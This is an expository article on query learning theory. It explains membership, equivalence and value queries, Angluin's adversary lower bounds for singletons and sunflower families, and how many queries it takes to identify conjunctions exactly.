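# Learning from membership and value queries, and the concept classes that polynomially many queries cannot identify

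## What a query learner may ask and what it must find

Query learning is a branch of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn and what resources they need. The learner must identify an unknown function. It can only query the function by choosing an input and reading the answer, and it can use each answer to choose the next input. A learner is judged mainly by how many queries it makes. The survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) lists names for the same problem in other fields, including group testing, interpolation, active learning and the guessing game.

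### Inputs, concepts and classes

The inputs here are mostly strings of n bits, and the input space is the set of all 2^n such strings. For n = 4, there are sixteen strings, from 0000 to 1111, and x1, x2, x3 and x4 stand for the four bits in order. A concept is a function that maps every input to yes or no. Equivalently, it is the set of inputs mapped to yes, which are called its positive examples. The target is the concept that the learner has to find.

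The running example is the target x1 ∧ ¬x3 on four-bit inputs, which means "the first bit is 1 and the third bit is 0". It is true on 1000, 1001, 1100 and 1101, and false on the other twelve inputs. This concept is a conjunction, an AND of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Its width, the number of literals, is 2. A conjunction of full width fixes every bit, so it is true on exactly one input and is called a singleton.

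The learner also knows a concept class, a set of concepts that contains the target. The class of conjunctions over n variables has 3^n members (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*), because each variable can appear plain, appear negated or be left out. On four bits, that makes 81 conjunctions. Without this restriction, the target could be any of the 65,536 yes/no functions on the sixteen inputs, and knowing its value on fifteen of them would not determine its value on the sixteenth.

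### The questions

The framework comes from three papers by Valiant and Angluin. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) gave the learner a routine called EXAMPLES, which returns a random positive example of the target, and one called ORACLE, which returns whether the target is true on an input the learner chooses. Valiant thought the random examples were necessary because a target that is true on only one input would otherwise require an exponential search or a stronger oracle. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) let the learner test single inputs and propose whole hypotheses, and showed that this is enough to exactly learn the regular languages (the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise). In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) set out the general catalogue of query types that the field still uses.

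In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and finds out whether the target labels it yes or no. For the target in the running example, a query on 1001 returns yes and a query on 1011 returns no.

In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a hypothesis. The reply either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. If the learner proposes x1 alone, the reply might be 1110 or 1010, since x1 is true on both inputs and the target is false. The learner cannot choose the counterexample, and Angluin requires a method to work whichever one comes back.

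The same catalogue includes queries that compare a hypothesis with the target as sets. For each such query below, a "no" answer comes with an input that proves it.

- Subset: does the target answer yes wherever the hypothesis does? (For x1 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ x4, yes.)
- Superset: does the hypothesis answer yes wherever the target does? (For x1, yes.)
- Disjointness: is there no input on which both answer yes? (For ¬x1, there is none.)

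A value query applies to a target that outputs numbers. The learner names an input and receives the target's output on it; the 2017 survey calls this a substitution query. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the learner may pick any input and receives the exact output but nothing about the intermediate steps. Each evaluation counts as one query. Suppose the target on four bits is 3x1 − 2x3. A value query returns 3 on 1000 and 1 on 1010. Membership queries to the concept "the output is above zero" would return yes on both inputs, so they would not reveal that the outputs differ.

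Membership and value queries require only that someone can run the target. The others require a party that can compare a hypothesis with the target over the whole input space, and Angluin doubted that a human expert could be relied on to answer equivalence queries correctly. (Membership queries can be awkward for an expert too. Her example is a learning system that would have to produce simulated X-rays of possible tumours for a doctor to classify.)

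An auditor who can reach a trained model only through an interface is in the learner's position, because she picks inputs and reads outputs but cannot see the weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) formalises API access in this way. Its learner is an adversary trying to copy the model's parameters, whereas an auditor may only want to measure one property.

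### What counts as success

Exact identification requires the learner to stop and output a single hypothesis that agrees with the target on every input. Some definitions allow the learner to flip coins and sometimes fail. *Quantum versus Classical Learnability*, for instance, requires success with probability at least 2/3 over the learner's coin flips, where success still means agreeing with the target on every input.

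PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning relaxes this. In Servedio's definition, the learner receives two small numbers, ε and δ, and random inputs drawn from an unknown distribution D, each labeled with the target's value. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis h whose error, the probability that h and the target disagree on a fresh input drawn from D, is at most ε. This guarantee must hold for every target in the class and every distribution D. In a common variant, the learner can also make membership queries.

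A singleton shows how much the criteria differ. Suppose the target answers yes on only one 40-bit string, and the learner outputs "always no". This hypothesis fails exact identification. Under the uniform distribution its error is 1/2^40, less than one in a trillion, so it is accurate enough for PAC learning at any practical ε. If the distribution put half its weight on the special string, the hypothesis would have error 1/2, but the learner would also have seen that string within a few examples. PAC learning measures error on the distribution that supplied the examples, so it gives no guarantee about any particular input that the distribution almost never produces. Servedio gives this as a reason for tolerating error, since a learner may have to see every possible input to rule out very rare exceptions if it must be exactly right.

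### What the cost counts

A class is cheap if polynomially many queries suffice, meaning a number that stays below some fixed power of n and of the size of the target's description. The description matters when a class mixes short and long concepts. Angluin's method for monotone DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions without negations, makes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries when the target has m conjunctions, and this is polynomial in both quantities. Here is how the usual yardsticks grow:

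| n | n² | n³ | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

At a thousand queries a second, 64,000 queries take about a minute and 2^40 take about 35 years. At n = 10, the last two columns are almost equal. "Polynomial" describes how the number of queries grows, so an exponential method can still be usable on small inputs.

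The number of queries a learner makes is distinct from its computing time. *Quantum versus Classical Learnability* calls a class "exact learnable" if polynomially many membership queries suffice, and "efficiently exact learnable" if the learner's whole computation also runs in polynomial time. Every query takes at least one step, so a polynomial-time learner makes at most polynomially many queries. But a learner that makes few queries can still be extremely slow. For example, one general strategy is to list every concept in the class and strike out those that the answers contradict, and for conjunctions on 40 bits that list starts with about 1.2 × 10^19 entries.

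The same gap exists in PAC learning. Servedio proves that (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) random examples are enough for any finite class C, provided the learner can find a member of C that fits all of them. For conjunctions on 40 bits, with ε and δ both at 0.01, this comes to about 4,900 examples. Polynomially many examples are enough even for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, but finding a circuit that fits them may take too much computation. Unlimited computing power would overcome that difficulty, but not a lower bound on the number of queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues call a class efficiently learnable only if both the number of queries and the running time are polynomial.

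Computing time can also depend on the form that the hypothesis may take. A proper learner must output a member of the concept class, written in the class's own notation. An improper learner may output any hypothesis that doesn't take too long to evaluate. Angluin reports that, for any fixed k of 2 or more, no algorithm can identify DNF formulas with at most k conjunctions in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone if its hypotheses must have that same form, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Yet every such formula can be rewritten as an AND of ORs with at most k literals in each OR. For example, (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (x3 ∧ x4) equals (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x1 ∨ x4) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4). Formulas of this second kind are easy to learn from equivalence queries, so a learner that may use them as hypotheses can identify the original DNF formulas in polynomial time.

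With equivalence queries, the restriction can also change the number of queries. If the target is a singleton and the learner may propose "always no", which is not a singleton, the counterexample is the target's one positive example, which identifies the target. With membership queries and exact identification, the restriction does not change the number of queries, because a hypothesis that is right on every input is the same function as some member of the class. Only the notation and the work of finding the hypothesis can differ.

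### The counting bound

For every class C, a deterministic learner needs at least log2|C| membership queries in the worst case to identify the target concept exactly. Its first query is fixed in advance, and each later query depends only on the answers so far. After k yes/no answers, there are at most 2^k possible answer sequences. If the class has more than 2^k concepts, two of them must produce the same sequence. The learner then outputs the same hypothesis for both and is wrong about at least one.

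Six yes-or-no answers give only 64 possible sequences, so no learner can always identify a target among the 81 conjunctions on four bits with fewer than seven membership queries. Randomness barely helps. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that a randomised learner that succeeds with probability at least 3/4 still needs log2|C| − 1 queries, where |C| is the number of concepts in the class. This form of the bound does not apply to value queries, because a single number can distinguish far more than two cases.

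The counting bound is often far below the number of queries a learner needs. To reach it, a learner needs queries that split the remaining concepts roughly in half, and a class may have no such queries. On four bits, each input satisfies exactly 16 of the 81 conjunctions, so a yes to the first query leaves 16 candidates, but a no leaves 65. The imbalance gets worse with more bits. On 40 bits, the counting bound is only 64 queries, but the answer to the first query is yes for only about one conjunction in eleven million, and a no rules out almost nothing.

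Two classes of the same size can need very different numbers of queries. A parity is defined by a subset of the bits, and its value is yes when an odd number of those bits are 1. There are sixteen parities on four bits, and the queries 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 identify any of them, because each reveals whether the target uses the bit set to 1. Four queries is log2 16, the minimum for a class of sixteen concepts. The sixteen singletons on four bits take fifteen queries in the worst case, which is the maximum for a class of that size.

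*A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) accounts for the difference by including a second quantity, γ(C), in its bounds. Each query is guaranteed to eliminate at least the share of the remaining concepts that its less helpful answer rules out. The best query for a set of remaining concepts is the one with the largest guaranteed share, and γ(C) is the smallest value of that largest share over all sets of two or more concepts in C. Up to constant factors, exact identification takes at least the larger of 1/γ(C) and log2|C| membership queries, and at most log2|C| divided by γ(C). For the singletons on n bits, γ(C) is 1/2^n, because when all 2^n concepts remain, a "no" eliminates only one.

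## Why singletons need 2^n − 1 membership queries

Identifying one of the sixteen singletons on four bits takes fifteen membership queries in the worst case, and identifying one on n bits takes 2^n − 1. Angluin proved this in 1988 with an adversary argument, in which an imaginary opponent answers the learner's queries. The opponent picks each answer to keep as many concepts as possible consistent with all the answers so far, without fixing a target at the start.

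### The adversary, step by step

The adversary keeps a set S of the strings that could still be the target. At the start, S contains all 2^n strings. As long as S has at least two strings, the adversary answers no to each queried string x and deletes x from S if it is still there.

Every "no" answer is consistent with any string left in S being the target, because the learner has not queried any of those strings. If the learner stops while two or more strings remain, the adversary can pick as the target one that the learner did not output. A learner that is always right therefore has to shrink S from 2^n strings to one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 queries because each query removes at most one string.

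Here is a full run for n = 3, with a learner that queries in no particular order:

| Query | String | Answer | Left in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 1 | 000 | no | 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 2 | 111 | no | 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 |
| 3 | 010 | no | 001, 011, 100, 101, 110 |
| 4 | 101 | no | 001, 011, 100, 110 |
| 5 | 011 | no | 001, 100, 110 |
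| 6 | 100 | no | 001, 110 |
| 7 | 001 | no | 110 |

After six queries, all answered "no", the target could still be either 001 or 110. The learner needs a seventh query to decide between them, although the counting bound for eight concepts is only three queries.

The adversary can choose the target at the end because a deterministic learner bases each query only on the earlier answers. If 110 had been the target from the start, the learner would have made the same seven queries and received the same seven answers. Maass and Turan (1992) make this point for adversary proofs in general in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models*.

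A learner also never needs more than 2^n − 1 queries. It can query every string but one, and if all the answers are no, the target is the string it left out.

Some other classes of the same size, like the parities, need far fewer queries. Maass and Turan also study the N sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, …, {1, …, N}. A membership query on a point near the middle shows which half contains the set's largest element, so binary search finds the target in about log2 N queries. With eight points, that is three queries instead of the seven needed for singletons. Binary search doesn't work for singletons because a "no" on 011 rules out only the singleton {011}.

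Bhattamishra and colleagues contrast singletons with their own result on single-head attention, a simple version of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. They recover the parameters of such a model with d-dimensional inputs from d² + d value queries. For d = 40, that is 1,640 queries, while identifying a singleton on 40 bits can take more than a trillion.

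### What luck can add

The adversary reacts to the learner's queries, so the argument above covers only deterministic learners. A randomized learner might, by chance, identify a target fixed in advance with fewer queries. To bound the probability of this, suppose the target is a uniformly random n-bit string and the learner makes q queries, then names one string.

The coin flips determine which q strings the learner queries if every answer is no, and which string it then guesses. The learner can be right only if the target is one of these q + 1 strings, which has probability at most (q + 1)/2^n. This bound holds for every outcome of the coin flips, so it also holds on average.

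A learner can reach the limit by testing items one at a time and, if none is the marked one, guessing among the rest. Pokharel and Lidar (2022), in *Better-than-classical Grover search via quantum error detection and suppression*, work out this strategy's success rate for a list of N items, one of which is marked. With no queries, a blind guess is right with probability 1/N. With one query, the learner can test its first pick and, if that is wrong, guess from the other N − 1 items. The first pick is wrong and the guess right with probability (N − 1)/N × 1/(N − 1) = 1/N, which raises the total to 2/N. Each further query adds another 1/N. On three-bit strings, four queries and a guess succeed with probability 5/8.

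At 1,000 queries a second, identifying a singleton on 40 bits takes 35 years in the worst case, which is the time needed for 2^40 queries. A random target turns up after about half that time on average. A learner that must succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every target needs about 23 years. The chance of finding a random target is about 1 in 12,700 after one day of querying and just under 3% after one year. An interface a thousand times faster would cut the 35 years to less than 13 days, but adding ten bits to the string would cancel the gain.

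The 2^n − 1 bound assumes that each query tests one string. Grover's algorithm, which runs on a quantum computer, queries a superposition of all the strings and needs only about (π/4) × 2^(n/2) queries, or roughly 824,000 for 40 bits. That number still grows exponentially with n, and an ordinary interface does not accept superpositions. In Pokharel and Lidar's largest experiment, on five-bit strings, two quantum queries found the target with probability up to 0.15, compared with 3/32 (about 0.09) for two ordinary queries and a guess.

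### Which other queries help

Angluin's adversary argument also works against three of the other query types if the learner may propose only singletons. Suppose the learner proposes {x}, the concept containing only x.

- Equivalence (is {x} the target?): the adversary answers no and gives x as the counterexample.
- Subset (does the target contain {x}?): again no, with x as the counterexample.
- Disjointness (do {x} and the target have no input in common?): yes.

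Each reply rules out only x, so each of these queries gives the same information as a membership query on x. A learner that mixes all four types still needs 2^n − 1 queries.

One superset query, by contrast, is enough to identify a singleton. If {x} does not contain the target, the counterexample is an input that is in the target but not in {x}. The target has only one input, so the counterexample is the target string. This works only because the reply includes a counterexample. Angluin also defines restricted queries, which return only yes or no, and a restricted superset query on {x} would test only whether x is the target string.

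An equivalence query on the empty set, the "always no" hypothesis, also reveals the target at once. Maass and Turan prove that, on a domain of N points, the worst-case number of counterexamples falls from N − 1 to 1 when the learner may also propose the empty set. They call this effect a curious "instability".

Adding the empty set to the class raises the worst case from N − 1 membership queries to N, because after N − 1 "no" answers the target could be either the singleton containing the last string or the empty set. Enlarging a class never reduces the number of membership queries needed, since a learner for the larger class also works on the smaller one. It can reduce the number of equivalence queries, because the learner has more hypotheses to propose.

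### Many sets that meet in one common set

No two singletons share an input. Angluin's Lemma 1 extends the argument to sets that overlap, as long as every pair has the same intersection. For example, any two of the sets {a, b, 1}, {a, b, 2} and {a, b, 3} have exactly a and b in common. Combinatorialists call such a family a sunflower. The shared elements form the core, and each set's remaining elements, which belong to no other set in the family, form a petal.

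**Lemma 1.** Suppose a class contains N different sets L1, …, LN, and there is a set K such that Li ∩ Lj = K for every pair i ≠ j. Then any learner that exactly identifies every Li using membership queries, subset queries and restricted equivalence queries needs at least N − 1 queries in the worst case.

The singletons are the case in which K is empty and N = 2^n.

The lemma's proof uses the fact that an input outside K belongs to at most one of the sets, because any two of them intersect in exactly K. The adversary keeps a set S of indices, initially 1 to N, and replies as follows while S has at least two members.

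- Membership query on x: if x is in K, the adversary answers yes, which is true of every Li. Otherwise it answers no and deletes the index of the set that contains x, if there is one.
- Restricted equivalence query on L: it answers no and deletes i if L happens to be Li.
- Subset query on L: if L lies inside K, it answers yes, which is again true of every Li. Otherwise it answers no, gives some input x that is in L but not in K as the counterexample, and deletes the index of the set that contains x, if there is one.

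Every set whose index remains in S is consistent with all the replies, and no query deletes more than one index. A correct learner cannot stop while S has two or more indices, so it needs N − 1 queries.

The lemma allows only restricted equivalence queries because K might itself be a hypothesis. In that case, a learner with full equivalence queries could propose K. Any counterexample would lie in the target's petal and in no other Li, so it would identify the target. The same method works for the singletons, where K is empty and the learner proposes the empty set.

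Lemma 2 covers the case in which K is not in the class, so the learner cannot propose it. The bound of N − 1 then holds even if equivalence queries return counterexamples. Any set L the learner proposes differs from K on some input, which the adversary returns as the counterexample. If the input is in K but not in L, every Li contains it, so the adversary deletes nothing. If it is in L but not in K, at most one Li contains it, so the adversary deletes at most one index. So for a sunflower of N sets, allowing the learner to propose the core can reduce the number of equivalence queries from N − 1 to one.

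Angluin's Lemmas 3 and 4 give the same bounds for classes in which every two distinct sets have the same union, with superset queries in place of subset queries. The simplest example is the class of concepts that contain every input except one.

### Automata, monotone formulas and patterns

A learner for a class must be able to identify the concepts in every family inside it, so a class that contains even one large sunflower requires many queries. For instance, the full-width conjunctions are exactly the singletons, so the bound also applies to conjunctions. Angluin finds the same structure in several richer classes.

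**Finite automata.** A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. An automaton that accepts only one n-bit string needs n + 1 states to count the symbols matched so far, plus one state for strings that can no longer be accepted. For the string 101, that makes five states. The automata with n + 2 states therefore include all 2^n singletons, so by Lemma 1, learning this class takes at least 2^n − 1 membership queries. Identifying an automaton with 42 states can take more than a trillion. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, describes the argument as one about passwords and notes that it holds even if the learner knows a bound on the number of states.

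An automaton can also accept nothing, so the core of this sunflower is a hypothesis and Lemma 2 does not apply. Counterexamples do help here. Angluin's 1987 algorithm uses both membership and equivalence queries, and runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

Equivalence queries alone are not enough, though. Angluin's 1990 proof uses a looser version of the singleton pattern, which she calls approximate fingerprints. She constructs families of automata in which every hypothesis of moderate size has an input on which only a tiny fraction of the family agrees with it. If the adversary returns that input as the counterexample, it rules out only that fraction. For the singletons, the input for the hypothesis {w} is w itself.

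**Monotone DNF.** These formulas, ORs of ANDs without negations, show that a target can be hard to identify even if it answers yes almost everywhere. Angluin takes 2n variables in pairs, x1 and y1, x2 and y2, and so on, and starts from the formula

C = (x1 ∧ y1) ∨ (x2 ∧ y2) ∨ … ∨ (xn ∧ yn),

which is true when both variables of some pair are 1. She then adds one more conjunction T, which contains exactly one variable from each pair. There are 2^n ways to choose T, and each gives a formula with n + 1 conjunctions. For n = 2, the four choices are x1 ∧ x2, x1 ∧ y2, y1 ∧ x2 and y1 ∧ y2.

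Adding T to C creates exactly one new positive example, the input that sets the variables in T to 1 and all the others to 0. If any other variable were also 1, it would complete a pair, and C would already be true. So any two of these formulas are both true exactly where C is true, and Lemma 1 gives a lower bound of 2^n − 1. For n = 40, C is true on about 99.999% of inputs, so the answer to almost any query is yes, and each of the 2^40 possible targets differs from C on just one input.

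C is itself a monotone DNF formula, so a single equivalence query on it would reveal the target. Angluin's general method for monotone DNF doesn't require C, and would need at most 42 equivalence queries and 3,280 membership queries for a target with 80 variables and 41 conjunctions. If the equivalence queries don't return counterexamples, the worst case is at least 2^40 − 1 queries.

Raymond Board pointed out to Angluin that disjointness and exhaustiveness queries do not help with these formulas either. In an exhaustiveness query, the last of the six types in her catalogue, the learner proposes a hypothesis and finds out whether every input is in either the hypothesis or the target. If not, the reply includes an input that is in neither. Every nonconstant monotone formula is true on the all-ones input and false on the all-zeros input. The adversary can therefore return the all-ones input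 for every disjointness query and the all-zeros input for every exhaustiveness query, and the learner gains nothing.

A pattern is a string of constants and variables, and its pattern language is the set of strings that result from replacing each variable with a non-empty string. For example, the pattern 0xx1 generates 0001, 0111 and 010101, but not 0011, because both copies of x must be replaced with the same string. A pattern without variables generates only itself, so the pattern languages include the singletons of all 2^n binary strings of length n. They don't include the empty set, because every pattern generates at least one string. By Lemma 2, learning them therefore requires 2^n − 1 queries, even with membership, subset and full equivalence queries together.

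Restricted superset queries, which were useless when the learner could propose only singletons, work well here because patterns can describe large sets. To test whether the third symbol of a five-symbol target pattern is 0, the learner proposes x1 x2 0 x4 x5, whose language contains the target's language exactly when that symbol is 0. Angluin's method uses these queries to find the target's length, then its constants, and then which positions share a variable. A target of length k over an alphabet of a symbols takes at most (k + 1) + ka + k(k − 1)/2 queries, which is 901 for a binary target of length 40. A membership query has to specify the whole string, so it cannot isolate one position like this.

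### A class that defeats all six query types

Each class so far can be identified with polynomially many queries of some type or combination of types. In a 1986 report, Angluin left open whether this is true of every class. Participants in a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, settled the question in autumn 1987 with a class called the double sunflower.

Let N = 2^n. The inputs are x1, …, xN, then y1, …, yN, and two special points, z1 and z2. The class has N concepts, C1, …, CN. The concept Cj contains z1, xj, and every y except yj. For N = 4, the concept C2 is {z1, x2, y1, y3, y4}. Each concept is a singleton on the x's and the complement of a singleton on the y's. No concept contains z2.

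The learner may propose any of the N concepts, and the adversary replies as follows:

| Query | Reply | Counterexample | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, xj | no | | Cj |
| Membership, yj | yes | | Cj |
| Membership, z1 | yes | | nothing |
| Membership, z2 | no | | nothing |
| Equivalence, Cj | no | xj | Cj |
| Subset, Cj | no | xj | Cj |
| Superset, Cj | no | yj | Cj |
| Disjointness, Cj | no | z1 | nothing |
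| Exhaustiveness, Cj | no | z2 | nothing |

No query rules out more than one concept, so the learner needs N − 1 queries even with all six query types. The y's ensure that this holds for superset queries. If the target is Ci and the learner proposes Cj, the inputs in the target but not in the hypothesis are xi and yj. Returning xi would identify the target, so the adversary returns yj, which shows only that the target is not Cj.

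The learner could avoid this lower bound if it could propose sets outside the class. The set that contains z1 and all the y's differs from Cj only on xj and yj, and either counterexample would reveal j. Angluin warns that her lower bounds depend strongly on the rule that every proposal must come from the class. A learner with only membership queries needs N − 1 queries on the double sunflower with or without that rule.

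## Why conjunctions are hard until one positive example is known

Identifying a conjunction exactly takes at least 2^n − 1 membership queries in the worst case because, as Angluin points out, the conjunctions that mention all n variables are the singleton sets of assignments.

Including the shorter conjunctions does not increase this worst case. On four bits, a learner can identify any of the 81 conjunctions with at most fifteen queries, the same number as for the sixteen singletons alone. The learner first queries the eight strings with an odd number of 1s. A conjunction that leaves out a variable is true on at least one of these strings, because flipping that variable's bit never changes the conjunction's value. If all eight answers are "no", the target must therefore mention every variable and be true on one of the other eight strings, which the learner can identify with seven more queries.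 If one of the first eight answers is "yes", the learner can identify the target with four more queries, as the next part explains.

Bhattamishra and colleagues list conjunctions, along with singletons, among the elementary classes that no learner can efficiently identify from queries alone. This is true of the class as a whole, but short conjunctions take far fewer queries to identify than long ones. Almost all of the queries are needed to find the first positive example.

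### From one positive example to the whole conjunction

Suppose the learner already has a positive example. It flips each bit of the example in turn, always starting again from the original, and queries the result. For the target x1 ∧ ¬x3 and the positive example 1001, the four queries are:

| Bit flipped | Query | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | no | x1 is in the target |
| 2 | 1101 | yes | the target does not mention x2 |
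| 3 | 1011 | no | ¬x3 is in the target |
| 4 | 1000 | yes | the target does not mention x4 |

A positive example makes every literal of the target true. Flipping one bit makes any literal on that variable false and leaves the others true, so the answer changes to no exactly when the target mentions the variable. The variable's value in the example shows whether it is negated. If 1001 is a positive example and the target mentions the third variable, the literal must be ¬x3 because the third bit is 0.

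The method needs n queries, and no method can always use fewer. Given the positive example, each variable is either absent from the target or appears with the sign it has in the example, which leaves 2^n candidates. Each query has a yes-or-no answer, so distinguishing 2^n candidates takes at least n queries in the worst case. No flip depends on the answer to another, so the learner can send all n queries at once.

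Starting from a negative example does not work. The input 0110 violates both literals of x1 ∧ ¬x3, and each of its four flips still violates at least one of them, so all four answers are no. A "no" does not reveal whether the input violates one literal or all of them, and the learner cannot tell whether a change has brought it closer to a positive example. (A score that counted the satisfied literals would remove this difficulty.)

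When the target is short, the learner can use fewer queries by flipping many bits of the positive example at once. The answer is no if at least one of the flipped variables is in the target. The learner then finds one such variable by repeatedly halving the group and testing which half contains one. It sets that variable aside and repeats the search on the rest, stopping when flipping all the remaining variables gives a yes. For a conjunction of width at most 3 on 1,000 bits, this takes at most 34 queries, compared with 1,000 when flipping one bit at a time. The counting lower bound is 28 queries.

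### How the cost grows with width

There are 2^k conjunctions that mention k particular variables and no others, and every input satisfies exactly one of them. For x1 and x3, they are x1 ∧ x3, x1 ∧ ¬x3, ¬x1 ∧ x3 and ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3. As in the singleton proof, the adversary answers "no", and each "no" rules out one conjunction. The learner therefore needs 2^k − 1 queries, even if it knows from the start which k variables the target mentions.

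For a learner that does not know the variables, there is a method whose cost is not much higher. It uses a list of inputs that shows every pattern of 0s and 1s on every choice of k variables. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, call such a list an (n, k)-universal set. On four bits, these five inputs show all four patterns on every pair of variables:

0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110

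A target of width at most k is true whenever its variables have the right values, so at least one input on the list is a positive example. For x1 ∧ ¬x3, that input is 1101, whose first bit is 1 and third bit is 0. Flipping each of its four bits in turn then identifies the target, using at most nine queries in total.

To find out how long the list has to be, draw m inputs at random. One random input shows a given pattern on k given variables with probability 1/2^k, so all m inputs miss it with probability (1 − 1/2^k)^m, which is less than e^(−m/2^k). There are at most (2n)^k combinations of k variables and a pattern. The probability that the list misses any of them is therefore less than

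(2n)^k × e^(−m/2^k).

This equals 1 when m = 2^k · k · ln(2n). A random list of that length, rounded up, has some chance of missing nothing, so a list of that length that misses nothing exists. Adding the n flips gives an upper bound of about 2^k · k · ln(2n) + n queries.

For n = 100, the two bounds and the time that the upper bound takes at 1,000 queries a second are:

| Width k | At least | At most | Time for the upper bound |
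|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 948 | 1 second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 54,355 | 54 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 111 million | 31 hours |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about 2.3 × 10^14 | 7,400 years |

At width 40, even the lower bound means 35 years of querying. The number of input bits, n, matters much less. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 at width 10 increases the upper bound only from about 54,000 to about 79,000, because the main term depends on n only logarithmically.

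If the width k is at most c · log2 n for some constant c, then 2^k is at most n^c, so the upper bound on the number of queries is polynomial in n. If k grows faster than any multiple of log n, the lower bound of 2^k − 1 grows faster than every polynomial in n.

The learner does not need to know the width in advance. It can work through a list for width 1, then one for width 2, and so on until it gets a "yes". The lists roughly double in length each time, so together they contain at most about twice as many inputs as the last one. Until the first "yes", the learner knows only that the target is wider than the widths it has finished checking.

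### Closing the gap between the bounds

The lower bound of 2^k − 1 doesn't count the extra queries a learner needs when it doesn't know which variables matter. Suppose the adversary answers no to every query. The learner cannot stop while two conjunctions of width k are still consistent with those answers, so its queries must include every pattern of values on every set of k variables, with at most one exception overall. Adding at most one input therefore makes the queries a universal set, so lower bounds on the size of universal sets apply, to within one query, to any deterministic learner. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* gives the resulting lower bound as 2^k · log n, up to a constant factor.

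The logarithm comes from the need to tell variables apart. For any k − 2 variables and any pattern on them, some number m of the inputs in the list have that pattern. No two of the other n − k + 2 variables can have equal values in all m inputs, because the list must include an input with the pattern where one variable is 1 and the other is 0. Each of the other variables therefore needs a different sequence of values, and m inputs allow only 2^m sequences, so m must be at least log₂(n − k + 2). With n = 100 and k = 10, there are 92 other variables, so each of the 256 patterns on the chosen eight requires at least seven inputs. A universal set therefore has at least 1,792 inputs, and a deterministic learner needs at least 1,791 queries rather than 1,023.

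A learner that accepts a small chance of failure can avoid most of the remaining queries. It queries random inputs until one is positive, instead of using a list that works for every target. At width 10, this takes 1,024 queries on average, and about 4,700 are enough to succeed with probability 99%. If the learner also uses halving instead of single flips, it needs on the order of 2^k · log(1/δ) + k · log n queries in total for failure probability δ. Bshouty and Costa obtain a bound of the same form for the larger class of all functions that depend on at most k variables, when δ is at most 1/k. Randomness doesn't remove the factor 2^k, because the limit on lucky guesses for singletons also holds for the 2^k conjunctions on k known variables.

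Knowing that a universal set exists does not tell us how to produce one. For n = 100 and k = 10, a random list about 14,000 inputs longer than the bound is complete except with probability one in a million, but checking a particular list directly would require testing about 1.8 × 10^16 combinations of variables and patterns. There are also deterministic constructions, including one cited by Bshouty and Costa that runs in time polynomial in 2^k and n. Its list is longer than the shortest possible by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of 2^k.

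A slightly larger list makes the flips unnecessary. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* describes a learner that queries a universal set for k + 1 variables in a single batch, then keeps the bits that have the same value in all the positive examples. A variable outside the target takes both values among the positive examples, because the list contains the target's pattern both with that variable set to 0 and with it set to 1.

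On four bits, the eight strings with an even number of 1s contain every pattern on every three variables. For the target x1 ∧ ¬x3, the positive examples among them are 1001 and 1100. These agree only on the first bit, which is 1, and the third, which is 0, so they determine the target. For n = 100 and k = 10, the batch contains about 119,000 inputs, roughly twice as many as the list followed by flips.

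### Conjunctions without negations

A monotone conjunction contains no negated variables, so the input with every bit set to 1 is always positive. The learner can start flipping bits from that input at once. If the target is x1 ∧ x4 over four variables, the queries 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 return no, yes, yes and no. Learning a monotone conjunction over n variables takes n queries, whatever its width, which is optimal by the counting bound.

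There are 2^n monotone conjunctions and 2^n full-width ones, but on 40 bits, identifying a monotone conjunction takes 40 queries, while a full-width one can take more than a trillion. The learner knows each variable's sign in the monotone class and has to find out which variables the target contains, whereas in the full-width class it knows that the target contains every variable and has to find out the signs. The learner can test whether a single variable is present with one input if all the other literals are true, but it has to know their signs to make them true. Negated variables would be no harder if the learner knew in advance which ones were negated, because it could then write down an input that satisfies every possible literal.

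The shortcut also depends on being able to query any input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies learners that receive random examples and may query only inputs close to them. On most random inputs, the learner's hypothesis must agree with the target even after an attacker changes up to ρ bits. For conjunctions under the uniform distribution, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with ρ, even with these local queries. A random input violates about half the literals of a long conjunction, or about 20 if it has 40, so a query that changes only a few bits will almost never reach a positive example.

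### When some queries go unanswered

The methods so far assume that every query gets an answer. In practice, a person may be unable to classify the inputs that a learner constructs. Lang and Baum ran into this problem in 1992 with a query-based method for recognising handwritten digits. People had to label blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were inconsistent.

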